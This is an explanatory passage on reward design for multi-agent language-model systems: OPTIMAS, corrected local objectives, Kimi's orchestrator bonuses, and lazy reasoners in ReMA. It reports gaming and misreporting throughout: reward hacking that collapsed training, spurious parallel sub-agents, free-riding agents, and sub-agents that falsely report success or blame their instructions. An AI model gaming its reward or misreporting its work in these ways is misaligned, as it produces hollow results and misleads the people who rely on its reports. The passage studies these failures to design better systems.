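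OPTIMAS has a safeguard against such updates. It picks a component at random and updates it using the local reward, for example by rewriting a prompt or training the weights with PPO. It then tests the whole system on 20 held-out inputs and keeps the change only if the total score rises. With so few inputs, one extra correct answer can be enough to pass this test.

### Why local rewards go out of date

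Changing one component can make the other components' local rewards wrong. Suppose a summariser passes its text to an answerer. The table shows the system's score.

| | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Original answerer | 60 | 50 |
| Improved answerer | 65 | 80 |

A local reward fitted with the original answerer favours short summaries. After the answerer improves, long summaries are better, but the old reward still favours short ones. Training the summariser further on that reward would then limit the system's performance.

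Changing one component may also make the local rewards of later components inaccurate. For example, if the summariser starts to write in a new style, the answerer receives inputs unlike those its local reward was trained on. Wu and colleagues therefore collect a small batch of new preference pairs after each accepted change and refit the local rewards on these and some older pairs. They also limit how much each component can change in one update, because the local reward is most reliable for systems close to the current one.

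Refitting makes up a large part of the computation. On a product recommendation system, initially training the local rewards took the equivalent of 120 runs of the whole system, refitting them took 100, and checking them on held-out inputs took about 93.

### Results on five systems

Wu and colleagues compared OPTIMAS with several other ways to tune the same systems. REINFORCE trains model weights directly on the final score. LLMSelector chooses a language model for each component. DSPy and TextGrad rewrite prompts.

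| System | Before tuning | Best competing method | OPTIMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 (REINFORCE) | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 (LLMSelector) | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| Multi-step questions | 33.8 | 44.9 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| Code generation | 36.7 | 35.7 (TextGrad) | 38.9 |

OPTIMAS was the only method that improved all five systems. The reported average relative improvement over the best baseline is 11.92%, but two of the five comparisons do not use the strongest baseline. The product recommendation comparison uses the untuned system instead of REINFORCE, and the code generation comparison uses TextGrad instead of the untuned system. Using the strongest baseline for each system lowers the average improvement to about 10.6%. The recommendation test has only 99 users, so a gain of three percentage points there means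 about three more correct predictions.

For two components, the researchers trained with local rewards of varying accuracy, and the more accurate rewards usually produced higher global scores. When GPT-4o was asked to judge outputs from 20 examples, it picked the better one only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. This suggests that a plausible judgement of one component's work can be useless for predicting the system's result.

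The learned rewards were also clearly wrong in some cases. When the researchers varied how many passages the search tool retrieved for the multi-step questions, the local reward was highest at 5 passages and the global score at 10, which is a small error. The error was larger for 3 passages, which had the lowest global score of the seven settings but the fourth-highest local reward.

Wu and colleagues never ran a test that removed only refitting, so the results do not show how much refitting helped. When they varied the number of new inputs per refit from 10 to 40, the final score on the multi-step questions stayed between 0.25 and 0.28. Changing the number of candidate prompts moved that score between 0.19 and 0.30 with no clear pattern, so small differences in these tests may be due to chance.

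### When no single component can improve

Wu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, OPTIMAS converges to a component-wise maximum, a configuration that no change to a single component can improve. It need not be the best configuration overall. Suppose one component writes data in format A or B and another reads only one of the two formats:

| | Reader expects A | Reader expects B |
|---|---|---|
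| Writer uses A | 70 | 10 |
| Writer uses B | 10 | 90 |

A system scores 70 when both components use A, 10 when only one switches to B, and 90 when both use B. If both start on A, perfect local rewards would keep them there, and the global check would reject a switch by either one alone. Wu and colleagues note that methods that improve one part at a time generally have this limit. Difference rewards share it because they also measure the effect of changing one agent while the others stay fixed.

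A hierarchy may solve this problem, because a manager that directs both components can instruct them to switch together. But the manager has to try the joint change to learn that it works, and both components have to follow the instruction.

### Correcting a local objective

In *Local Work, Global Progress*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) start from an existing local objective and correct it. In their framework, each agent owns one part, or block, of a shared solution and tries to lower a loss. They define objective mismatch as the difference between what the local and global objectives reward. For instance, a software module can pass its own tests but produce a format that another module cannot read.

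More local search does not fix a mismatch. It may only solve the wrong problem more accurately. A global check can reject a bad proposal, but the agent still does not learn which alternative to try. Ilin and Richtárik therefore add a correction for each candidate. If block $b$ changes from $x_b$ to $u$, the exact correction is the global change minus the local change:

$$R_b(u;x) = \left[F(x_{-b},u) - F(x)\right] - \left[L_b(u) - L_b(x_b)\right]$$

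Here $F$ is the global loss and $L_b$ the agent's local loss. In their two-block example, each block is 0 or 1, each local loss equals the block's own value, and the global loss is

$$F(x) = (1-x_1) + (1-x_2) + \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

Each agent's local loss is lowest at 0, but the best joint solution sets both blocks to 1. Both blocks start at 0, where the global loss is 2.

| Change | Change in local loss | Correction | Change in global loss |
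|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 from 0 to 1, while block 2 is 0 | +1 | −1.75 | −0.75 |
| Block 2 from 0 to 1, after block 1 has changed | +1 | −2.25 | −1.25 |

Without the correction, neither agent would move, but with it the global loss falls from 2 to 1.25 and then to 0. The correction for block 2 was also −1.75 at the start, but became −2.25 once block 1 had changed. An outdated correction would still favour the right change here but underestimate its benefit.

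Exact corrections do not make it safe for agents to change at the same time. When both rovers are on target A, each would gain by moving to B, but if both move, they leave A uncovered. In a second example from Ilin and Richtárik, either of two changes alone lowers the loss from 2 to 1, but both together raise it to 3. Their coordinator therefore checks each proposal against the global loss. It then combines only changes to blocks that do not interact, or checks the combinations too.

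### When does more local search help?

The main theorem in Ilin and Richtárik bounds the expected gap between the team's loss and the best possible loss. After $K$ rounds, starting from a gap of $\Delta_0$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_K] \le (1-\alpha)^K \Delta_0 + \frac{B}{\alpha}\left[1-(1-\alpha)^K\right], \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mu q}{\kappa}.$$

The term $B$ measures errors in the corrections. Progress depends on three other quantities:

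- **The task ($\mu$).** The best improvements that the agents could make separately must add up to at least $\mu$ times the remaining gap.
- **The search ($q$).** Each agent finds, on average, at least this fraction of the improvement available under its corrected objective.
- **The interactions ($\kappa$).** The coordinator has to sort the agents into this many groups so that no two agents in a group interact.

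Suppose $\mu = 0.5$, $q = 2/3$ and $\kappa = 3$, so $\alpha$ is 1/9. With exact corrections, the bound falls to about 9% of the original gap after 20 rounds. Now suppose there are three agents, and each agent's correction is exact at the best candidates but wrong by an average of 1 at the proposals the agent returns. The bound then levels off at 9. Perfect local search would lower this floor to 6, and only more accurate corrections could lower it further. The floor is a worst-case limit, so the team may do better, for example if the errors do not change which candidate looks best.

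The theorem excludes problems like the one with the writer and reader. When both use format A, neither can improve alone, so the separate improvements add up to 0 while a gap remains. Therefore, no positive $\mu$ satisfies the condition, even with exact corrections.

Ilin and Richtárik tested the effect of correction errors on an artificial task in which half of the six agents had the wrong local target. With exact corrections, all 2,000 runs reached the optimum. Without corrections, none of 2,000 did, and the average gap to the optimum stopped at 31, about half its starting value. The researchers then added a fixed error to each correction. Errors below 0.605 had no effect because they never changed a decision. An error of 1 left an average gap of about 3, and an error of 2 left a gap of 30. Quadrupling the amount of local search made almost no difference.

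Obtaining corrections also takes time. In a database test, Ilin and Richtárik compared learning the costs from completed queries with measuring them in advance. Learning took 35% less time than measuring when a few expensive cases kept recurring, but 64% more when expensive cases were common and rarely recurred.

### Language models that route robots

The strongest test of these corrections used language-model agents. On each of two maps, three copies of GPT-OSS-120B each planned routes for three of the nine robots. The overall loss was the sum of the robots' arrival times plus 100 for each collision. An agent's local loss counted only its own robots. When the coordinator discovered collisions between different agents' robots, the correction added them to the local loss.

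| Planner | Plans that delivered every robot without collisions | Average gap on map 1 | Average gap on map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with corrections | 40 of 40 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Team without corrections | 2 of 20 | 313.1 | 181.4 |
| One agent for all nine robots | 39 of 40 | 12.0 | 19.5 |

The uncorrected agents solved their own parts well. On the first map, they delivered every robot in every run, and without the collision penalty their average gap would have been only 3.1. In 6 of the 10 runs on that map, every agent reached the best possible plan by its own measure, so no agent could improve by changing its plan, and the collisions remained. The coordinator checked the global loss throughout, but the check alone did not remove these collisions.

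However, the uncorrected agents also received no information about the other agents' robots, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a better objective from that of better information. A test in which agents observed the other robots' routes but were not penalized for hitting them would help separate the two.

The corrections became more accurate as the coordinator found more collisions. The average error at the agents' proposals fell from about 100 in the first round, equal to one undiscovered collision, to a few units within six or seven rounds. The theorem requires accuracy only at each agent's best candidate and the one it proposes, so it doesn't need an error bound that covers every possible route, which would exceed 10,000.

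The search also took about 30% less time when the coordinator tested every combination of the three agents' proposals instead of accepting one agent's change per round. When the coordinator merged all the changes without checking them, the plan got worse in 32 of 185 rounds on the first map.

The theorem's bound held in every round, although it was often very loose. In six of the team's final plans across the two maps, the agents were stuck where only a joint change could help. All six plans were within 3 of the optimum, a smaller loss than delaying one robot by four time steps would cause.

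## What happens when language models are trained as orchestrators and sub-agents?

Suppose a user wants the latest annual revenue of 50 companies. A single language-model agent would have to look them up one after another, and the growing record of its searches could crowd out earlier results. An orchestrator can instead create ten sub-agents that work in parallel, give each one five companies and combine their answers. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines such a system as a hierarchy in which one orchestrator plans the task and, as it goes, creates sub-agents with different roles, tools or underlying models.

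Language-model orchestrators and sub-agents communicate in ordinary sentences, so a sub-agent can follow an instruction before any joint training, whereas a worker in TAG has to learn what its manager's signals mean. The orchestrator also decides how many sub-agents to use. Its reward usually comes from a check of the final answer, not from the sub-agents, so these systems are not reward cascades. But their designers face the same difficulty of rewarding one level for results that depend on another.

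### Rewarding an orchestrator for delegating

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has published an unusually detailed account of training an orchestrator. In the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}}$$

The first part, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the result of the whole task. The second rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, and the third for the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the sizes of these two bonuses.

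Each bonus addresses a particular failure. An orchestrator that has not yet learned to delegate may do better by working alone, so it never practises delegating. The parallel bonus counters this failure, which the Kimi Team calls serial collapse. But that bonus encourages spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator creates many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. The finish bonus is meant to prevent this.

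The table shows how the bonuses interact, using invented numbers and a weight of 0.3 for each bonus.

| Strategy | Task result | Parallel score | Finish score | Total with parallel bonus only | Total with both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Create pointless subtasks that mostly fail | 0.55 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Divide the task sensibly, with little practice | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 1.01 |
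| Create trivial subtasks that always succeed | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 1.15 |

With the parallel bonus alone, pointless subtasks earn the most. Adding the finish bonus makes sensible delegation earn more than subtasks that fail. Trivial subtasks, such as adding two small numbers, still earn more than either, so the finish bonus cannot prevent pointless delegation by itself.

The Kimi Team closes this loophole by reducing both weights to zero over the course of training, so that eventually only the task result counts. If practice has by then raised the result of sensible delegation from 0.50 to 0.80, the orchestrator will keep delegating. If the result is still 0.50, the orchestrator does better by going back to working alone. Designers could leave a potential-based bonus in place without changing which policy is best, but the Kimi Team's bonuses don't have that guarantee.

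The timing of the reduction is therefore important, but Moonshot has not published it. Chenchen Zhang surveyed 84 papers, systems and benchmarks in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) and found no principled rule for when to withdraw such bonuses. Zhang also notes that Moonshot's public material lacks the data and component tests that other researchers would need to reproduce the method. This makes it hard to tell how much each part of the reward contributed.

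### Counting only the longest branch

The Kimi Team also limits how long the orchestrator can take, measured in critical steps. In each stage $t$ of a task, the count includes the orchestrator's own steps and those of the slowest sub-agent:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

Suppose a search takes 30 steps, and the orchestrator uses one step to divide it among three sub-agents. If each sub-agent takes 10 steps, the search uses 11 critical steps. If one takes 28 and the others take one each, it uses 29. The limit on critical steps therefore favours dividing the work evenly.

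Adding 20 sub-agents that each spend five steps on something pointless leaves the total at 11, even though the system now takes 131 steps instead of 31. Under this measure, the orchestrator neither gains nor loses by adding pointless sub-agents. A designer who cares about how much computation the system uses would need to penalise them separately.

For training, the Kimi Team wrote tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose gradually during training. On broad searches, the trained system scored 79.0% on a measure that penalises missing and incorrect items, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and it was up to 4.5 times as fast.

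### Why freeze the sub-agents?

Only the orchestrator learns in this system. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training algorithm treats whatever they return as an observation from the environment.

The Kimi Team gives two reasons for this choice. The first is that the final result is a poor guide to what each sub-agent did. In the revenue example, the final table can be correct even if one sub-agent made a mistake that another caught, and it can be wrong because of one sub-agent out of ten. Training all eleven agents on the final result would reward some bad work and punish some good work. The second reason is stability, since the orchestrator has an easier problem to learn if its sub-agents stay the same.

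Freezing the sub-agents avoids the question of how to align them. They cannot learn to exploit a badly chosen local reward, but they also cannot improve. Suppose they tend to guess when they can't find a company's revenue. If wrong guesses lower the orchestrator's own reward, it might learn to ask for a source or to give each company to two sub-agents, but it cannot train the sub-agents to stop guessing. Layered learning in robot soccer had the same limitation when an upper skill depended on a frozen lower one.

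Kimi's team starts training with small sub-agents to save computation, then switches once to larger ones. Habits that suited the small models, such as checking everything twice, may then waste effort until further training removes them.

Moonshot's later pages describe much the same approach. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page for the next version, summarises it as "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach" and lists the same three kinds of reward. The maximum scale has grown from 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps in Kimi's launch post for K2.5 to 300 and 4,000 in Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a page that offers the newer K3 model and names the same training method. In the launch post for K3, Kimi (2026) describes more than 20 sub-agents working in parallel to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events, but does not say how the company rewarded the orchestrator or the sub-agents.

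Other companies have disclosed less. Zhang's survey found that, as of May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had described products with parallel agents or sub-agents, but had not said whether they used reinforcement learning to train the agents to coordinate.

### A planner and a reasoner with the same reward

If designers do train both levels, the simplest option is to give them the same reward. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a planner, which decides how to approach a mathematics problem, and a reasoner, which carries out the detailed steps. Both agents learn from whether the final answer is right, apart from small adjustments such as rewards for correct formatting. This shared reward satisfies even the strictest definition of local-global alignment, because each agent's reward is the global objective.

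In the simplest version, the planner writes one complete plan and the reasoner follows it. Wan and colleagues found that this version scored higher on average than language models trained as single agents. They also built a version in which the two agents take turns. Both agents in that version are the same neural network with different instructions, so training one role also changes the other.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that in the turn-taking version, the trained reasoner often returned a blank reply or repeated what the planner had written. They call such a reasoner a lazy agent, one that shares the team's reward while contributing almost nothing.

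In one of their examples, the task is to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 2,520. The reasoner gave an empty reply, the planner declared the problem finished, and the reasoner submitted 2,520 instead of the correct answer, 1,260. In a system that Zhang and colleagues had repaired, the planner instead had the reasoner identify the repeated letters, and the reasoner found both.

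To measure laziness, the researchers blocked all of the model's attention to the words in one agent's latest contribution. They then calculated how much the model's predictions for the next step changed, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of predictions. A blank reply has little influence by this measure because hiding it barely changes the predictions.

They compared several versions of a model with 7 billion parameters on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

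| Version | Score on MATH500 (%) | Influence of the reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained planner and reasoner | 75.0 | Substantial |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 | Much lower than the planner's |
| Trained with ReMA, plus instructions not to give trivial replies | 75.6 | Closer to the planner's, but still below the untrained level |

The same comparison includes a fourth score of 78.4, which the text does not explain. It probably belongs to the repaired system, which scored 78.6 in the main results.

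The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is only three problems, so it is weak evidence that training made the pair worse. The change in influence is more informative. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's kept growing.

### Why did the reasoner stop contributing?

ReMA's turn-taking version learns with GRPO, which makes several attempts at each problem and compares their rewards. Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and four of eight attempts are correct. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Every turn in an attempt receives the same advantage, so if the planner solves the problem alone, GRPO reinforces the reasoner's blank reply as strongly as the planner's calculation. A difference reward would give the reasoner a reward of zero for that reply.

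The two agents can also get stuck in this arrangement, because changing alone may not benefit either of them. The reasoner gains little by repeating calculations the planner already does, and the planner has to do them itself as long as the reasoner returns blanks.

Zhang and colleagues point to another cause in the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the attempt, $T$. If $Z_t$ is the update that turn $t$ would otherwise produce, the actual update is

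$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}.$$

Their theorem compares a short and a long exchange that begin the same way and earn the same final reward. The short exchange produces a larger update at a given turn unless $Z_t$ is larger in the long one by a factor of at least the ratio of their lengths. Suppose a blank reply leads to a two-turn exchange and a proper reply leads to a four-turn exchange. If both end in the correct answer and the updates are otherwise equal, training reinforces the blank reply twice as strongly.

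However, the same division makes failures count more in short exchanges too:

| Reasoner's reply | Weighted advantage if the answer is right | Weighted advantage if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blank, two turns in total | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Proper, four turns in total | +1/4 | −1/4 |

Zhang and colleagues write that training also penalises the shorter exchange less when both fail, but this doesn't follow from the theorem, because a larger update after a failure is a larger penalty. If both kinds of reply succeed half the time, as in this example, the larger updates after success and failure cancel, and the division favours neither kind. But the division magnifies any difference in success rate, so if blank replies happen to do slightly better than average early in training, the reasoner will sooner learn to give them.

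The theorem therefore shows that the length of an exchange distorts the size of the updates, but it doesn't prove that agents become lazy. The experiments provide more direct evidence. During the first 20 training steps, exchanges with lazy replies consistently had fewer turns than the others, and performance improved when the researchers removed the division.

### Rewarding influence

Removing the division did not fully solve the problem, so Zhang and colleagues made two other changes. The first was a bonus for steps that influence the next step. For each step in an exchange, they compared the probability of the next step with and without the current one in view. They then averaged the result over steps from different attempts that expressed nearly the same idea, so the score would depend less on wording. The published formula gives a negative score to a step that makes the next one more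 likely, but the sign is probably a misprint, since the bonus is meant to reward influence.

The second change allows the reasoner to discard its earlier work and start again. This matters because longer conversations give it more chances to build on a mistake. The reward for a restart depends on what happens when the researchers hide the reasoner's earlier replies:

| Final answer | Hiding earlier replies makes that answer more likely | Hiding earlier replies makes that answer less likely |
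|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | +1 |

For example, if the final answer is right and the earlier replies were making that answer less likely, the reasoner was correct to discard them. Both bonuses have a weight of 0.1, so the final answer remains the main source of reward.

The repaired system did better than both ReMA and a single agent trained with GRPO. The table gives the average score over seven sets of mathematics problems.

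| Model size (parameters) | Untrained pair | ReMA | Single agent trained with GRPO | Repaired system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.6 | 42.6 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 50.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 62.5 |

ReMA improved on the untrained pair of agents at every model size, so a team with a lazy agent can still learn something. But a single agent learned more, so there was no reason to use a team. ReMA's training was also unstable. With the 7-billion-parameter model, its reward fell to zero after about 150 steps, while the repaired system kept working.

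Zhang and colleagues then left out one change at a time, using the 7-billion model:

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full repair | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Division by the number of turns restored | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| No influence bonus | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| No restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

Each change seems to help. The largest gap on AIME24 is only two problems out of 30, so the differences on OlympiadBench, a larger set, are more convincing.

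Influence is still a proxy for contribution. A confident mistake can change the rest of a conversation as much as a useful correction. If the influence bonus were weighted much more heavily, an agent might learn to write whatever changes its partner's next step, whether or not the change helps.

In another attempted repair, Zhang and colleagues added a score for each turn from a separate model trained to judge mathematical reasoning. Training collapsed after 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. The shared reward was aligned with the overall goal but gave the reasoner too little incentive to contribute, and adding the per-turn scores gave both agents a proxy to exploit.

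### Other ways that orchestrators fail

Zhang's survey lists five failures that can arise when designers train an orchestrator. It gives no measurements for them, and the evidence ranges from developers' reports to Zhang's own reasoning.

| Failure | What happens | Basis in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Serial collapse | The orchestrator stops creating sub-agents | Based on Moonshot's account |
| One dominant agent | Nearly all the work goes to a sub-agent that is slightly better than the rest | Inferred from how shared rewards work |
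| Over-communication | Agents send more messages to collect rewards for messages | Described as observed, without figures |
| Aggregation leakage | Text copied from sub-agents' summaries looks like new progress | Described together with one system's remedy |
| Change of team size | An orchestrator trained with one number of sub-agents has to manage another | Inferred, with few studies so far |

The last failure could affect Kimi. Moonshot described training K2.5 with up to 100 sub-agents and later offered up to 300. An orchestrator that combines 100 reports well may miss important details in 300, but the survey found little research on this.

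The survey separately lists five ways to exploit rewards in teams: pointless parallel work, free-riding, padded messages, needless tool use, and a judge that drifts along with the model it judges. Zhang writes that researchers have directly measured at least two of these but doesn't say which. Free-riding has clear experimental support, since influence measurements in ReMA show it developing during training.

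### Shared credit in long tasks

The survey also argues that a shared reward becomes less useful as tasks get longer. When every decision receives the same credit for the final result, the effect of any one decision becomes harder to detect as the number of decisions grows. Zhang makes this argument informally and doesn't estimate how quickly the reward becomes less useful.

In the earlier example of a team of 100, an agent had to try a useful action about 400 times to measure its effect among the others' contributions. If a task had 1,500 decisions that varied in the same way, the same precision would take about 6,000 trials.

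Real decisions differ much more in importance. A message that points out a fatal flaw in a plan may save the whole task, which would make its effect easier to detect. But equal credit reinforces that message no more than a routine one from the same attempt. Freezing the sub-agents reduces the problem because the algorithm then assigns credit only to the orchestrator's decisions, not to every step the sub-agents take.

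Even then, an orchestrator that creates a sub-agent and succeeds never observes what would have happened if it had worked alone. Comparing tasks where it delegated with tasks where it didn't would be misleading, because it may delegate mainly on harder tasks. The survey found no method that solved this problem directly, and none that explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the problem by comparing alternative decisions that share the same history. Its orchestrator divides a task into intermediate goals and makes a plan for each. During training, the researchers return to an earlier decision, have the orchestrator choose again, and run the rest of the task. As in Kimi K2.5, only the orchestrator learns.

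Each decision earns separate rewards for later success, low cost and a valid plan. The cost reward compares alternatives from the same point, so it would penalise the pointless sub-agents that Kimi's critical steps ignore. The success reward is the estimated probability that a decision is better than one that failed in every attempt. This makes it depend on the number of attempts as well as the success rate:

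| Successful attempts | Success rate | Reward for success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 0.95 |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 0.99 |

The decision that succeeded in four of eight attempts earns slightly more than the one that succeeded in both of its two attempts. There is stronger evidence that the first decision sometimes works, but the second is probably better. The reward would rank them correctly if both had the same number of attempts. This local reward can therefore be misaligned with the overall goal even though it comes directly from final results.

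The effect may be small in practice. Liu and colleagues report beating the strongest alternative on all seven of their benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. Because their orchestrator learned to manage sub-agents from descriptions of their abilities, it also worked with ones it had not used in training.

### When sub-agents' reports train the orchestrator

The system in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a reward cascade, because the sub-agents' reports help train the orchestrator. A sub-agent can pause and ask the orchestrator for a clearer goal, another tool or more time. With each request, it has to describe its progress, state what it needs and include evidence such as a tool's output.

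The system then judges whether the orchestrator could have avoided the problem. The orchestrator is at fault if a sub-agent asks for clarification because its instructions were vague, but not if the user changed the task halfway through. When the orchestrator is at fault, the system writes advice on how to improve the original decision. It shows this advice to a copy of the orchestrator and trains the orchestrator to choose as the advised copy would. The final task reward remains part of the training.

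Small orchestrators trained this way had a 10% higher success rate, in relative terms, than those trained with other methods. The advice carries more information than a number could, because a request for a missing tool shows how to fix a bad decision and also that it was bad, which is all a reward of −1 shows.

The method depends on accurate reports and on correctly judging who was at fault. The same model serves as both judge and orchestrator, so its judgements may repeat the orchestrator's mistakes. If designers also trained the sub-agents, a sub-agent might learn to blame its instructions whenever that brought it an easier task, much as a worker in a cascade may gain by misreporting its reward.

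A false report of success would be harder to notice than an unnecessary request for help. Zhang's survey lists fabricated tool success as a risk when designers reward tool use, but gives no figure for how often it happens. It also notes that orchestrators usually combine sub-agents' results by summarising them, which can lose details and does not reliably show how certain each claim is.

Freezing the sub-agents gives them no new incentive to lie, but their reports can still be false. The orchestrator's reward can add to the problem. If a finish bonus counted a subtask as complete whenever a sub-agent reported it done, the orchestrator would get more reward by choosing sub-agents that always report success than by choosing ones that admit failure. Checking the subtask itself, where possible, would remove this incentive.
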